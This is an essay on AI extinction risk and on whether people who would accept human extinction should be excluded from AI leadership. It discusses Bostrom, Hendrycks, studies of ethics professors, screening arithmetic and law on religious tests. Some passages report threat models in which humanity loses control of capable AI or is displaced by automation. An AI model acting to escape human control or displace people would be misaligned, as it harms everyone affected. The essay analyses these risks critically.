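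Accepting a seemingly modest risk of extinction can be reckless if the decision is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that AI might save us from other dangers that threaten humanity. Häggström points out that if an AI company accepted a 2% risk for each new model, and its competitors did the same, humanity's chance of surviving 35 such releases would be just under 50%.

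The argument's weakness is that *L* is only one of three numbers. A leader with an *L* of 1,000 will also accept a 10% risk if he values the benefit at 100 instead of 1. And if he badly underestimates the risk, like the executive who applied for the release committee, he will go ahead without realising that the risk exceeds his own limit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger ones. A selfish person does not want humanity to die out, and certainly does not want to die himself, but he may have a great deal to gain.

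### The gamble on longer lives

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make human extinction a subject of research, has made the most detailed case that the benefit of superintelligence could be large enough to justify an enormous risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that 170,000 people die every day and that the rest of us will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, which is also dangerous to leave untreated, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

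His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. That would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *p* of killing everyone immediately, launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *p* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off falls to 33%.

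Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but people whom a successful launch would have saved die in the meantime. When the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best in his model, and in most other cases the best delay is less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, there is no need to wait long, and if it is negligible, waiting usually has little point, although at an extremely high risk the best choice is never to launch. For many settings he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

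The 97% figure is the level of risk below which average life expectancy would rise, but that doesn't show how much risk people should accept. At 97%, everyone would have a 3% chance of living about 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying at once. The average is 42 years, but very few people would take that chance. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out people's concern for future generations and does not mention consent.

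In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. In a comment on the LessWrong version, he writes that he would not argue that this stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it might be one component of a more plausible view.

That restriction matters a great deal because it keeps *L* small. In the model, extinction means the loss of about 40 years for each person now alive, which is close to how an equivalence theorist would count it. If we also count Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, with 73 years of life each, those people would lose 36,500 trillion years through extinction, while success would give the eight billion people now alive about 11 trillion extra years in total. The cut-off would then fall from 97% to about 0.03%, unless superintelligence would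 also prevent some other extinction.

In Bostrom's example, a longer life for everyone now alive can justify a very high risk only if the loss of later generations counts for little, so the example does not show that a leader's view of extinction is unimportant. It does show that people who discount that loss may simply want to save their parents, and need not be misanthropes or admirers of machines.

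Defenders of exclusion can add that other people can check a leader's estimates of *p* and *B*, for instance through outside audits, but cannot check how much he minds extinction. This is a reason to worry about *L*, but also a reason to doubt that an interview panel could measure it, especially when every applicant knows which answer the panel wants.

### Staking other people's lives

The argument from consent does not require anyone to measure a leader's values so exactly.

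1. Nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their permission, or that of an authority they accept.
2. A risk of human extinction exposes everyone.
3. Most people reject the doctrine that human extinction could be acceptable for the sake of something else.
4. A leader who raises the risk because he believes that doctrine is gambling with other people's lives for a reason they reject.
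5. So a society may keep him out of posts in which he could do this.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver carrying a family of three. A drawbridge is opening ahead, and jumping the gap would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks whether he should try it, and the family says no. Häggström wrote this shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and noted that Sam Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. GPT-5 did not kill everyone, but a driver who jumps the gap without asking his passengers has done something wrong even if the car lands safely.

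Permission on this scale is hard to define. A surgeon needs each patient's agreement, but no AI company could get agreement from everyone on Earth. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when individuals cannot opt out of a project. Häggström would settle for democratic approval through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

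AI companies sometimes consult the public, but they decide what to ask. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* mentions an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans help revise the written principles for Anthropic's model, Claude. Obsolete objects that companies ask people how they would adjust the machine but never whether to build it. For the purposes of this argument, the objection is fair, because people who help revise a model's principles have not thereby agreed that it should be built.

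However, an executive who risks human extinction for money has no more permission to do so than one who risks it for a happier universe. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were building technology that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on controlling future AI systems, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the risk over the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a critical opinion column.

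People can take part in such a project for various reasons even if they consider human extinction the worst thing imaginable. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that the heads of AI companies are desperate because they are a few years away from building something that scares them. He said they would like something to defuse the race but generally do not believe anything can. Häggström suggests several other motives, including commercial pressure, confidence that their own company can handle the danger, and the belief that it is important for humanity that their company gets there first.

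Supporters of exclusion can accept all this and say that neither kind of executive should be allowed to take the risk. There may still be a reason to treat them differently, because they might respond differently to regulation. A company that endangers people for profit will probably stop if a law makes doing so unprofitable, and an executive who feels trapped in a race might welcome a law that also bound his competitors. But someone certain that a civilisation of machines would be worth more than humanity might see the same law as an obstacle to the greatest good in history.

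A leader who would accept human extinction might ignore the public's answer, but he might also respect it, like the utilitarians described earlier who lose the vote on limiting AI and accept the result. The consent argument therefore supports a rule against imposing extinction risks without permission, whatever the motive. It supports excluding people for their views only when there is good reason to think they would ignore the public's answer.

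### "Suicidal Compassion"

AI Frontiers' essay of September 2026 claims that there are such people at AI companies already. The essay is written in the first person plural, but *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Dan Hendrycks as its author. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. He calls the influence of utilitarianism an *insider threat*, a term for the danger that people with legitimate access will misuse it, like a guard who lets in the thieves. His argument is roughly this:

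1. Utilitarianism can recommend replacing humans with AIs, or risking human extinction to create a vast number of happy AIs.
2. Many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean strongly that way.
3. AI may soon be capable of causing human extinction.
4. These people could therefore use their positions to pursue an outcome that the public rejects.
5. So the public should regard their influence as an insider threat, and the government should block it when it can.

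Hendrycks traces the danger to utilitarian impartiality, which the argument from wellbeing for replacing humans also relies on. He notes that the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer admires the physician Paul Farmer, who considered it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to reserve 0.01% of resources for humans does not reassure Hendrycks. He thinks utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs.

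He considers utilitarians a greater threat than accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence, because he thinks utilitarian reasoning is more common among the industry's leaders and because it sounds kind. An employee who says openly that humans should make way for fitter machines may soon lose their job, but one who talks about reducing suffering will seem considerate and may persuade people.

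The evidence for these claims is uneven. The table separates what people have said from whom they know.

| What the essay cites | Kind of evidence | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom on super-beneficiaries | Published argument | Two philosophers |
| Matthew Adelstein on handing control to reflective AIs, and Tom Davidson on AI takeover | Published arguments | Writers who have worked at Forethought, a think tank |
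| Remarks by Richard Sutton, Guillaume Verdon and Larry Page | Stated views, though Page's are second-hand | People Hendrycks classes as accelerationists |
| Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept replacement by morally superior AIs | One researcher's estimate | The whole profession |
| Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of effective altruist organisations who is now a strategist at Anthropic | Personal tie | The head of Anthropic |
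| Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky | Personal tie | A leader of Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's personality, was married to Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism | Personal tie | A philosopher at Anthropic |
| Effective altruists hold the main leadership posts in alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind | Membership of a movement, without names | Senior staff |

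Hendrycks does not identify any of the people he quotes on replacing humanity or handing over control as a utilitarian at an AI company. His evidence about the companies' own staff consists of housemates, marriages and involvement in effective altruism. The involvement in effective altruism is the strongest evidence, because many effective altruists do reason in a utilitarian way. But the movement is also almost obsessively worried about human extinction, as one reply to the forum post remarks.

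Hendrycks admits that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. But he worries that they might still risk it for a much better future, partly because utilitarians see permanent human control as a form of "lock-in" that could deprive AIs of a great deal of wellbeing.

This is the argument about *B*/*L* again, and it works only if these people assign a low *L*. We can't tell whether they do from their utilitarianism alone. A total utilitarian who expects happy AIs to outlive humanity may think that little would be lost. If he expects the AIs to feel nothing or to be miserable, he will assign extinction a far greater loss than most people do, because he also counts every happy life that humans would have gone on to create. We can't infer what someone expects of AI from his choice of housemate ten years ago, so we would have to ask him.

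Reports about opinions inside Anthropic would be more useful, but those available are disputed. Obsolete quotes an Axios story in which unnamed sources say that many people at Anthropic think humans should let a superintelligent AI make some decisions for them, and that industry executives object to this. The story also mentions a product slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei replied that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that legitimate democratic processes should govern it. He was rejecting a more sweeping claim than the one Axios attributed to his company. But *Being Against Handoverism* suggests that the criticism came largely from OpenAI, a competitor. Also, someone who wants AIs to make some decisions may still want humanity to survive indefinitely.

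The timing of Hendrycks's proposal is also odd. He would have the US government wait until AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, but he also says that engineers and philosophers with roots in effective altruism are shaping the values of AI models now. If these people are as dangerous as he believes, waiting would be too late, because the models that take over the research will already reflect their influence. And if effective altruists do lead alignment work at several companies, blocking them would remove many of the people whose job is to keep AI under human control.

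In the meantime, Hendrycks recommends that AIs follow common-sense morality, and offers a theory called *Eigenism* as a formal version of it. On this theory, people should care more about the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to, so parents may put their own child before a stranger's. Hendrycks says that Eigenism generally reaches conclusions most people would accept. But he objects to letting a worldview that most of the public rejects guide AI, and the public has not endorsed Eigenism either.

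It is also unclear how much danger excluding utilitarians would remove. Critch, whose estimates Hendrycks uses, and Tsimerman have classified the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes killing that nobody intends from killing intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. In its story about individuals, terrorists rehearse their attack in simulated worlds. Some want to punish humanity for its crimes, some want to end suffering, some want a fresh start for AI and some simply enjoy power. A screen for AI company staff would not cover them unless they applied to work there.

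In the story about unintended killing, businesses adopt robots because they work better, governments grant the robots rights, and solar panels gradually replace farmland until most of the remaining people starve. Successionists might welcome this, but it could happen without them. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely each story is, so their classification cannot be used to work out what share of the danger comes from people who would accept extinction. But it does show that a company could exclude all of these people and still help cause extinction.

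## Whether a stated philosophy predicts what a leader does

Every argument for exclusion depends on the claim that people who would accept human extinction are more likely than others to help cause it. Nobody can test this directly, because there are no past cases of human extinction to study. The closest evidence is about whether professors eat meat, what students buy for lunch, and a few people who have killed for their beliefs. It suggests that beliefs affect conduct, but often much less than you would expect from what people say they believe.

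### Ethics professors at dinner

The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years studying whether ethics professors behave differently from their colleagues. For their main study, *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 philosophers with other specialities and 167 professors from other departments. The professors said what they thought people ought to do, and what they did themselves, on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother. The researchers could check some of the answers.

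Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

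Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. BioEdge (2025) reports that ethicists answered 62% of them and non-philosophers 58%, again not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered 64.3% of the test emails. That gap is discouraging for a company that plans to ask applicants how they would behave, since these professors had little to gain by exaggerating.

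In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a summary of their work, Schwitzgebel and Rust write that ethicists on average behave no differently from other professors. In one of their studies, ethicists were also no more or less likely than other professors to act on the attitudes they expressed. A 2011 draft of the main study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports that ethicists' attitudes and behaviour matched most closely on voting, which takes an hour or so every few years, and least closely on giving to charity, which costs money.

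Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the work with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists held stronger moral attitudes but did not differ in behaviour or consistency. The one exception was that the ethicists were more likely to be vegetarians. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*.

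These studies are weaker evidence against exclusion than they may seem. They mostly test whether people who study ethics behave differently from people who don't, but the question about leaders is whether people who hold a particular view do. Ethicists who condemn meat may well eat less of it than ethicists who see nothing wrong with it, even if ethicists on average eat as much as everyone else.

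People can also fall short of a demanding standard without effort, as the ethicist does by ordering steak. The same inertia should make an efilist less dangerous if he would have to build a weapon to act on his philosophy. But a successionist on a committee that decides whether to release an AI model may only have to vote yes, as his employer wants him to. Because his philosophy then favors the easy choice, the professors' failure to live up to their principles is weak evidence of what he will do.

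### When belief does change conduct

Schwitzgebel found a clearer effect among students. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), he, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the other did the same with an article on charitable giving. Each group could also watch a video on its topic.

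The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others. In a questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

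An argument taught in an ordinary class changed what students bought, at least for a while. If only the extra 14% of students persuaded by the class had changed their habits, they would have had to give up nearly all their meat to produce a fall of seven percentage points. It seems more likely that some students bought less meat without ever agreeing that eating it was wrong. The researchers could not tell which part of the teaching made the difference.

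Strength of conviction also matters. Psychologists call an attitude a *moral conviction* when the person holding it sees it as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people with stronger moral convictions about an election are more likely to vote in it. For *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide. People with strong moral convictions about the issue trusted the court less beforehand and were more willing to reject a ruling they disliked.

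This finding bears on the argument from consent, which depends on whether a leader would respect a public decision that went against him. Telling a survey that a court got it wrong is very different from defying the court, but the finding gives some support to the fear that a convinced successionist would treat a vote against AI as an obstacle. It gives much less reason to worry about someone who is merely indifferent to humans being replaced. The AI researcher who told Vox's reporter that he was okay with extinction "on the cosmic level" may have felt no duty to act on that view.

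Broad attitudes also predict particular acts badly. For *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation* (1979), Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked 244 women about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. The correlation between a woman's general attitude to birth control and her use of the pill was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between her attitude to using the pill during those two years and her use of it was 0.57.

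"Would it be bad if there were no humans?" resembles the first of these questions. A question like "Would you release this model next spring, at a 5% risk of killing everyone, if the regulator had said no?" is closer to the second and should predict what a leader does much better. But unlike the women in the study, who had no reason to mislead anyone about the pill, an applicant for a powerful job would have a strong reason to say that he would wait for the regulator.

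### Palm Springs and Tokyo

In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the bombing "an intentional act of terrorism" driven by "antinatalist beliefs". Truthdig thinks this was the first time the word "antinatalist" had appeared in an official FBI crime report. Prosecutors later charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying chemicals for the bomb and said he shared Bartkus's views. Park died in custody before trial.

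Bartkus's beliefs very likely had something to do with the attack, since he thought nobody should be born and his target was a fertility clinic. But he had also lost a close friend a few weeks earlier, and many people have held some version of his philosophy without hurting anyone. Truthdig describes him more precisely as an efilist and notes that most antinatalists explicitly reject violence.

How dangerous the belief looks depends on which believers one counts. Suppose there are 300 efilists and 100,000 antinatalists, though both totals are guesses. If prosecutors were right about Park, the case involves one in 150 efilists, which is an alarming rate, but one in 50,000 antinatalists. The FBI's label fits antinatalists, although efilists might be the group that deserves attention from someone hiring for a pathogen laboratory.

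The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a more frightening example, because it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing people could benefit their souls, and he predicted an apocalyptic war. The sect tried and failed to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the city's subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

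But Asahara expected his followers to survive that war, so a devoted member could have sincerely said that human extinction would be terrible. He might then have passed the value test, which excludes people who think extinction would not be bad. The subway attack also had the more ordinary purpose of disrupting a police raid that the sect expected.

Aum had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, and prosecutors charged about 190 of them with crimes. That is around 2%, a very high rate for any group, though it includes people accused of much less than releasing sarin. A laboratory would have been right to turn away an Aum chemist in 1994, because he would have belonged to a secretive organisation that was making weapons, under a leader who ordered murders and expected obedience. Someone who reads Benatar alone doesn't belong to any such organisation.

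These cases show that beliefs about death and the end of the world can contribute to mass violence. They don't show how often this happens, because people don't hear about the thousands who hold such beliefs and live peacefully. To measure the danger of a belief, one would also need to know how often people without it commit mass violence.

Truthdig argues that Silicon Valley's successionists are a far greater threat than "lone wolves like Bartkus" because they have the power to shape the future. That may be true, but this power only affects what they could do if they acted on their views, and the argument doesn't establish how likely they are to act.

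### How many people in AI hold such views

Estimates of how common successionism is in AI come mainly from Andrew Critch. In 2024 he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seemed to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

Critch was reporting an impression, and his colleagues were not a random sample. Someone known for worrying about extinction probably hears more opinions about it than most people do, and some of those who told him that humanity did not deserve to survive may have been joking or in a bad mood. But others may have agreed with them and kept quiet because they knew he would disapprove.

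AI Frontiers attributes figures of 5% and 10% to Critch for two groups of successionists. Together these could come to 15%, which is above the top of his 2024 range. Critch may have revised his opinion after more conversations. The later figures may also cover a wider group, since being comfortable with extinction is a weaker attitude than being okay with causing it. Either way, the later figures do not independently confirm the earlier estimate, because both come from him.

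The same two percentages also appear in surveys of AI researchers, but there they are forecasts. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another wording of the question produced a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A researcher's estimate of how likely this outcome is doesn't indicate whether they would mind it.

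A larger survey does not settle the question either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" According to the title, the answers suggest that they are not very concerned about an existential threat. But researchers may leave out extinction because they think it is unlikely or less urgent than biased software, and neither reason implies that they would accept it.

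No one seems to have published a survey of whether a representative sample of AI researchers would accept human extinction. Such a survey would not be difficult to run, but it would have to be anonymous, distinguish a gradual and voluntary end from a violent one, and include a question about whether the respondent would go ahead if most people objected. Until someone runs it, no one can responsibly say much more than that the share who would accept extinction is probably a few percent, possibly more.

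The share of people who hold such views may also matter less than how senior they are. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said that AI researchers regularly discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. In the extracts from David Price's essay on Slashdot, Lanier adds that the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence".

Critch expects successionists to do harm mostly without violence. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first very capable AIs and die out, and a further 50% chance that it would die out through slow automation of the kind in his story about robots and solar panels. In that second case, successionists would mainly have to tolerate the automation and use their growing wealth to continue it. One reader replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so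 the harder task would be convincing them that extinction was coming. If that is right, removing successionists from a few companies would do little to prevent the outcome Critch thinks most likely.

### What a screen would remove

A made-up example shows how much a company might gain from excluding everyone who would accept human extinction. Suppose it employs 1,000 people, and 50 of them hold this view. Suppose also that one in 100 of those who hold it, and one in 1,000 of the other employees, would do something that seriously endangered humanity.

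The 50 holders then account for 0.5 of the 1.45 expected dangerous people, and the other 950 account for 0.95. Excluding the holders would cut the expected number by about 34%, and the company would dismiss 100 people for every dangerous person it removed. If it replaced the holders with people who do not hold the view, the replacements would add back 0.05 expected dangerous people, and the reduction would fall to 31%.

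This also assumes that the company knows who the 50 are. If 30 of them conceal their view, the company can exclude only 20, and the reduction is about 14%. Concealment would be easy. Several people at the Worthy Successor symposium were willing to discuss the end of humanity only if their names weren't printed, and after xAI parted with Michael Druggan, any sensible successionist would hesitate to post their views. Those who hide their view may also be more dangerous, since anyone planning to act on it would have the strongest reason to hide it.

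In the table, other employees remain at one in 1,000 throughout, and each row changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Expected dangerous people | Removed by exclusion | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.45 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Holders are no more dangerous than others | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Holders are twice as dangerous as others | 1.05 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Holders are 100 times as dangerous as others | 5.95 | 5 | 84% |
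| Only 10 people hold the view | 1.09 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100 people hold the view | 1.90 | 1 | 53% |
| 30 of the 50 conceal it | 1.45 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 30 conceal it and account for nine-tenths of the holders' danger | 1.45 | 0.05 | 3% |

The result depends most on how much more dangerous we assume holders are than other people. Varying that ratio moves the result from 5% to 84%, and nobody knows its true value. The studies of professors suggest that it could be close to one for many ordinary decisions, but the efilists might be a reason to fear that it is much higher. For some holders, such as an antinatalist who also opposes creating conscious machines, it could even be below one, and replacing them would then make the company slightly more dangerous.

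Leaders can hide that they would accept human extinction, which limits what exclusion can achieve even if the ratio is enormous. The more a company punishes the view, the fewer people will admit to holding it.

The absolute rates also matter. If both groups were only a tenth as dangerous, exclusion would still remove 34% of the danger, but the company would have to exclude 1,000 people for each dangerous one. If the interviewers wrongly classed 5% of the other 950 employees as holders, the company would also exclude about 48 people who had never accepted human extinction.

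The company could not easily replace the guesses with data, either. Even if one in 100 people who hold the view would do something dangerous, there is about a 5% chance that the company could watch 300 of them and see no dangerous acts. Few companies employ that many such people, and no one could correct the estimate after an act that killed everyone.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that all 1,000 employees are equally powerful. If one of the 50 runs the company and the rest write software, the outcome depends almost entirely on that one person, and a percentage based on the whole staff is of little use. A board choosing a chief executive has to judge an individual. The board could reasonably ask what a candidate thinks about extinction, but it will usually have far better evidence, such as years of the candidate's past decisions.

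### Character and reliability

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale, see personality as a source of danger. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), they focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that people with these traits are unusually likely to seek power and do terrible things with it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They would like researchers to develop tests for these traits that are hard to cheat.

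Such traits may be more common among managers than in the general population. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 corporate professionals for *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010) and found that about 4% met researchers' threshold for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1% of people generally. But their companies had picked them for management training, so they were not a representative sample of business leaders.

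One advantage of character over philosophy as a predictor is that it shows in how someone treats other people. Former colleagues can say whether an executive lies, enjoys humiliating subordinates or takes revenge on critics, for example by threatening an engineer who reported a fault. The executive can do little to change that history, though he can change his stated view on human extinction overnight.

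The weakness of testing for malevolence is that manipulative people are good at manipulating interviewers. Most existing tests are questionnaires, on which a sadist can deny enjoying cruelty, and Althaus and Baumann admit that this is a serious problem. A rival could also use the word "psychopath" as loosely as Musk uses "extinctionist". Malevolent traits probably predict tyranny better than extinction, since a narcissist who had conquered the world would want people in it to admire him. A board that tested only for malevolence would miss a kind and honest successionist, though it might stop several other people who are unfit for power.

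Governments have long used a different approach, *personnel reliability programs*, which continuously screen people with access to nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. Supervisors and doctors look for heavy drinking, drug use, mental instability, debts and carelessness, and they can suspend someone's access at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US armed forces removed thousands of people a year from nuclear duties under these programs, often for abusing drugs or alcohol.

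An officer who drinks on duty should not handle a warhead, whatever he would have gone on to do. But it is hard to say how much good these removals did overall, because the people removed no longer had the chance to cause an accident or a deliberate disaster, and nobody knows how many of them would have.

An interviewer who asked Bruce Ivins about the value of human survival would probably have learned nothing about whether he was dangerous. Ivins was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators thought he wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine programme to which he had given much of his career, a motive unrelated to ending humanity.

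The US government then asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether everyone who worked with the most dangerous pathogens should go through a reliability program. In its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the board advised against adding a national requirement to the existing background checks. It found too little evidence that such programs catch insider threats to justify the burden on research. It preferred to encourage scientists to take responsibility for one another and report worrying behaviour.

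A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later reviewed Ivins's medical records and was more critical. It concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him away from anthrax, and that the Army could have read the records but had not. The two reports can be reconciled, because a particular history can be plainly alarming even if a national program would seldom find another like it. The panel also had the benefit of hindsight, which makes warning signs much easier to see.

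If well-funded programs that draw on medical files and years of observation have such an uncertain record, an interview about philosophy is unlikely to do better. The programs do keep checking people after hiring them, which a screen for beliefs would also need to do.

### Beliefs that come with the job

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a reason why repeated checks might matter. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that people who build AI are under psychological pressure to find successionism attractive. Most of them know the basic argument that much more powerful minds might not stay under human control, yet they work to make AI more powerful. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to think well of themselves. Successionism relieves the discomfort, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, building it is noble.

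Kulveit lists other pressures, such as sadness about becoming obsolete, a wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of assuming that new technology makes life better. He expects the tension to grow as very capable AI approaches, and to be strongest among the people who work closest to it.

If he is right, a company that screens only at hiring will screen too early. An engineer who had never thought about the subject could pass honestly at 25 and be a successionist at 30. The people most likely to change would be those in the most sensitive jobs. His account also makes any link between belief and conduct harder to interpret. If a survey found that successionists were more common among people who do risky AI work, the belief could have led them to take risks, but the reverse would be equally possible. If the work led to the belief, removing the believers would leave the risky work in place,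 and their replacements might come to believe the same thing.

Kulveit offers no data for this. One commenter objected that a very similar essay could explain away concern about AI safety, and that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping worries about the people who predict doom. The objection is fair when the question is whether successionism is true, since a comforting belief can still be correct. It does not affect the narrower question of when people acquire the belief, which a company could study by giving new employees an anonymous questionnaire and repeating it two years later.

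Kulveit also says that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. People more often tell themselves that it is better if the good guys build AI first, or that the risk is not that high. Someone who has talked himself into either belief will keep working on the same model and can truthfully tell an interviewer that he would hate to see humanity die out.

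## Objections from freedom of belief and from moral error

Even if an interviewer could tell exactly what each applicant believed about human extinction, many people would object to rejecting anyone for their beliefs. They think a free society should judge officials by their conduct, and they worry about what happens when the people screening applicants are mistaken or dishonest. American and European law gives these objectors considerable support, but it allows more exclusion than they may expect.

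### Religious tests for office

From the 1660s to the 1820s, England's Test Acts kept Catholics and many Protestant dissenters out of government by making officials swear to doctrines that these groups could not accept. The National Constitution Center in Philadelphia says religious tests were also common in the American states when the framers wrote the US Constitution. North Carolina, for example, barred anyone who denied the truth of Protestantism from office. Some defenders of these tests said they left everyone's conscience free, because holding office was a privilege, not a right.

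Article VI of the Constitution provides that "no religious Test shall ever be required" for federal office. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Religious Test*, no court has interpreted this clause and no federal official has faced a formal religious test.

The leading case is *Torcaso v. Watkins* (1961). Maryland's governor appointed Roy Torcaso a notary public, but the state refused to commission him because he would not declare a belief in God. Maryland's highest court reasoned that the requirement compelled no one, since nobody had to be a notary. The US Supreme Court ruled for Torcaso under the First Amendment. It held that the state could not bar him by criteria the Constitution forbids, even though the post was optional, and quoted an earlier decision that the freedom to believe is absolute but the freedom to act cannot be.

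Article VI covers "any Office" and makes no exception for important ones, even though a defender of exclusion might hope that courts would treat a pathogen board differently because a notary cannot cause human extinction. If the antinatalist virologist held her view as part of a faith, a law barring her for it would closely resemble Maryland's. This would be true even if her faith had no god, because the court counted Buddhism and Secular Humanism among religions that do not teach belief in one.

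If her antinatalism were purely philosophical, she would have to rely on freedom of speech and association, and *United States v. Robel* (1967) would be a closer precedent. Congress had made it a crime for members of certain communist organisations to work in defence facilities, and prosecutors charged Eugene Robel, a shipyard machinist. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it did not distinguish active from passive members or sensitive from ordinary jobs. The Court accepted that Congress could keep people out of sensitive posts if they would use them to disrupt defence production. A law excluding people who would accept extinction would therefore be more likely to survive if it covered only high-stakes roles and people likely to act on their views.

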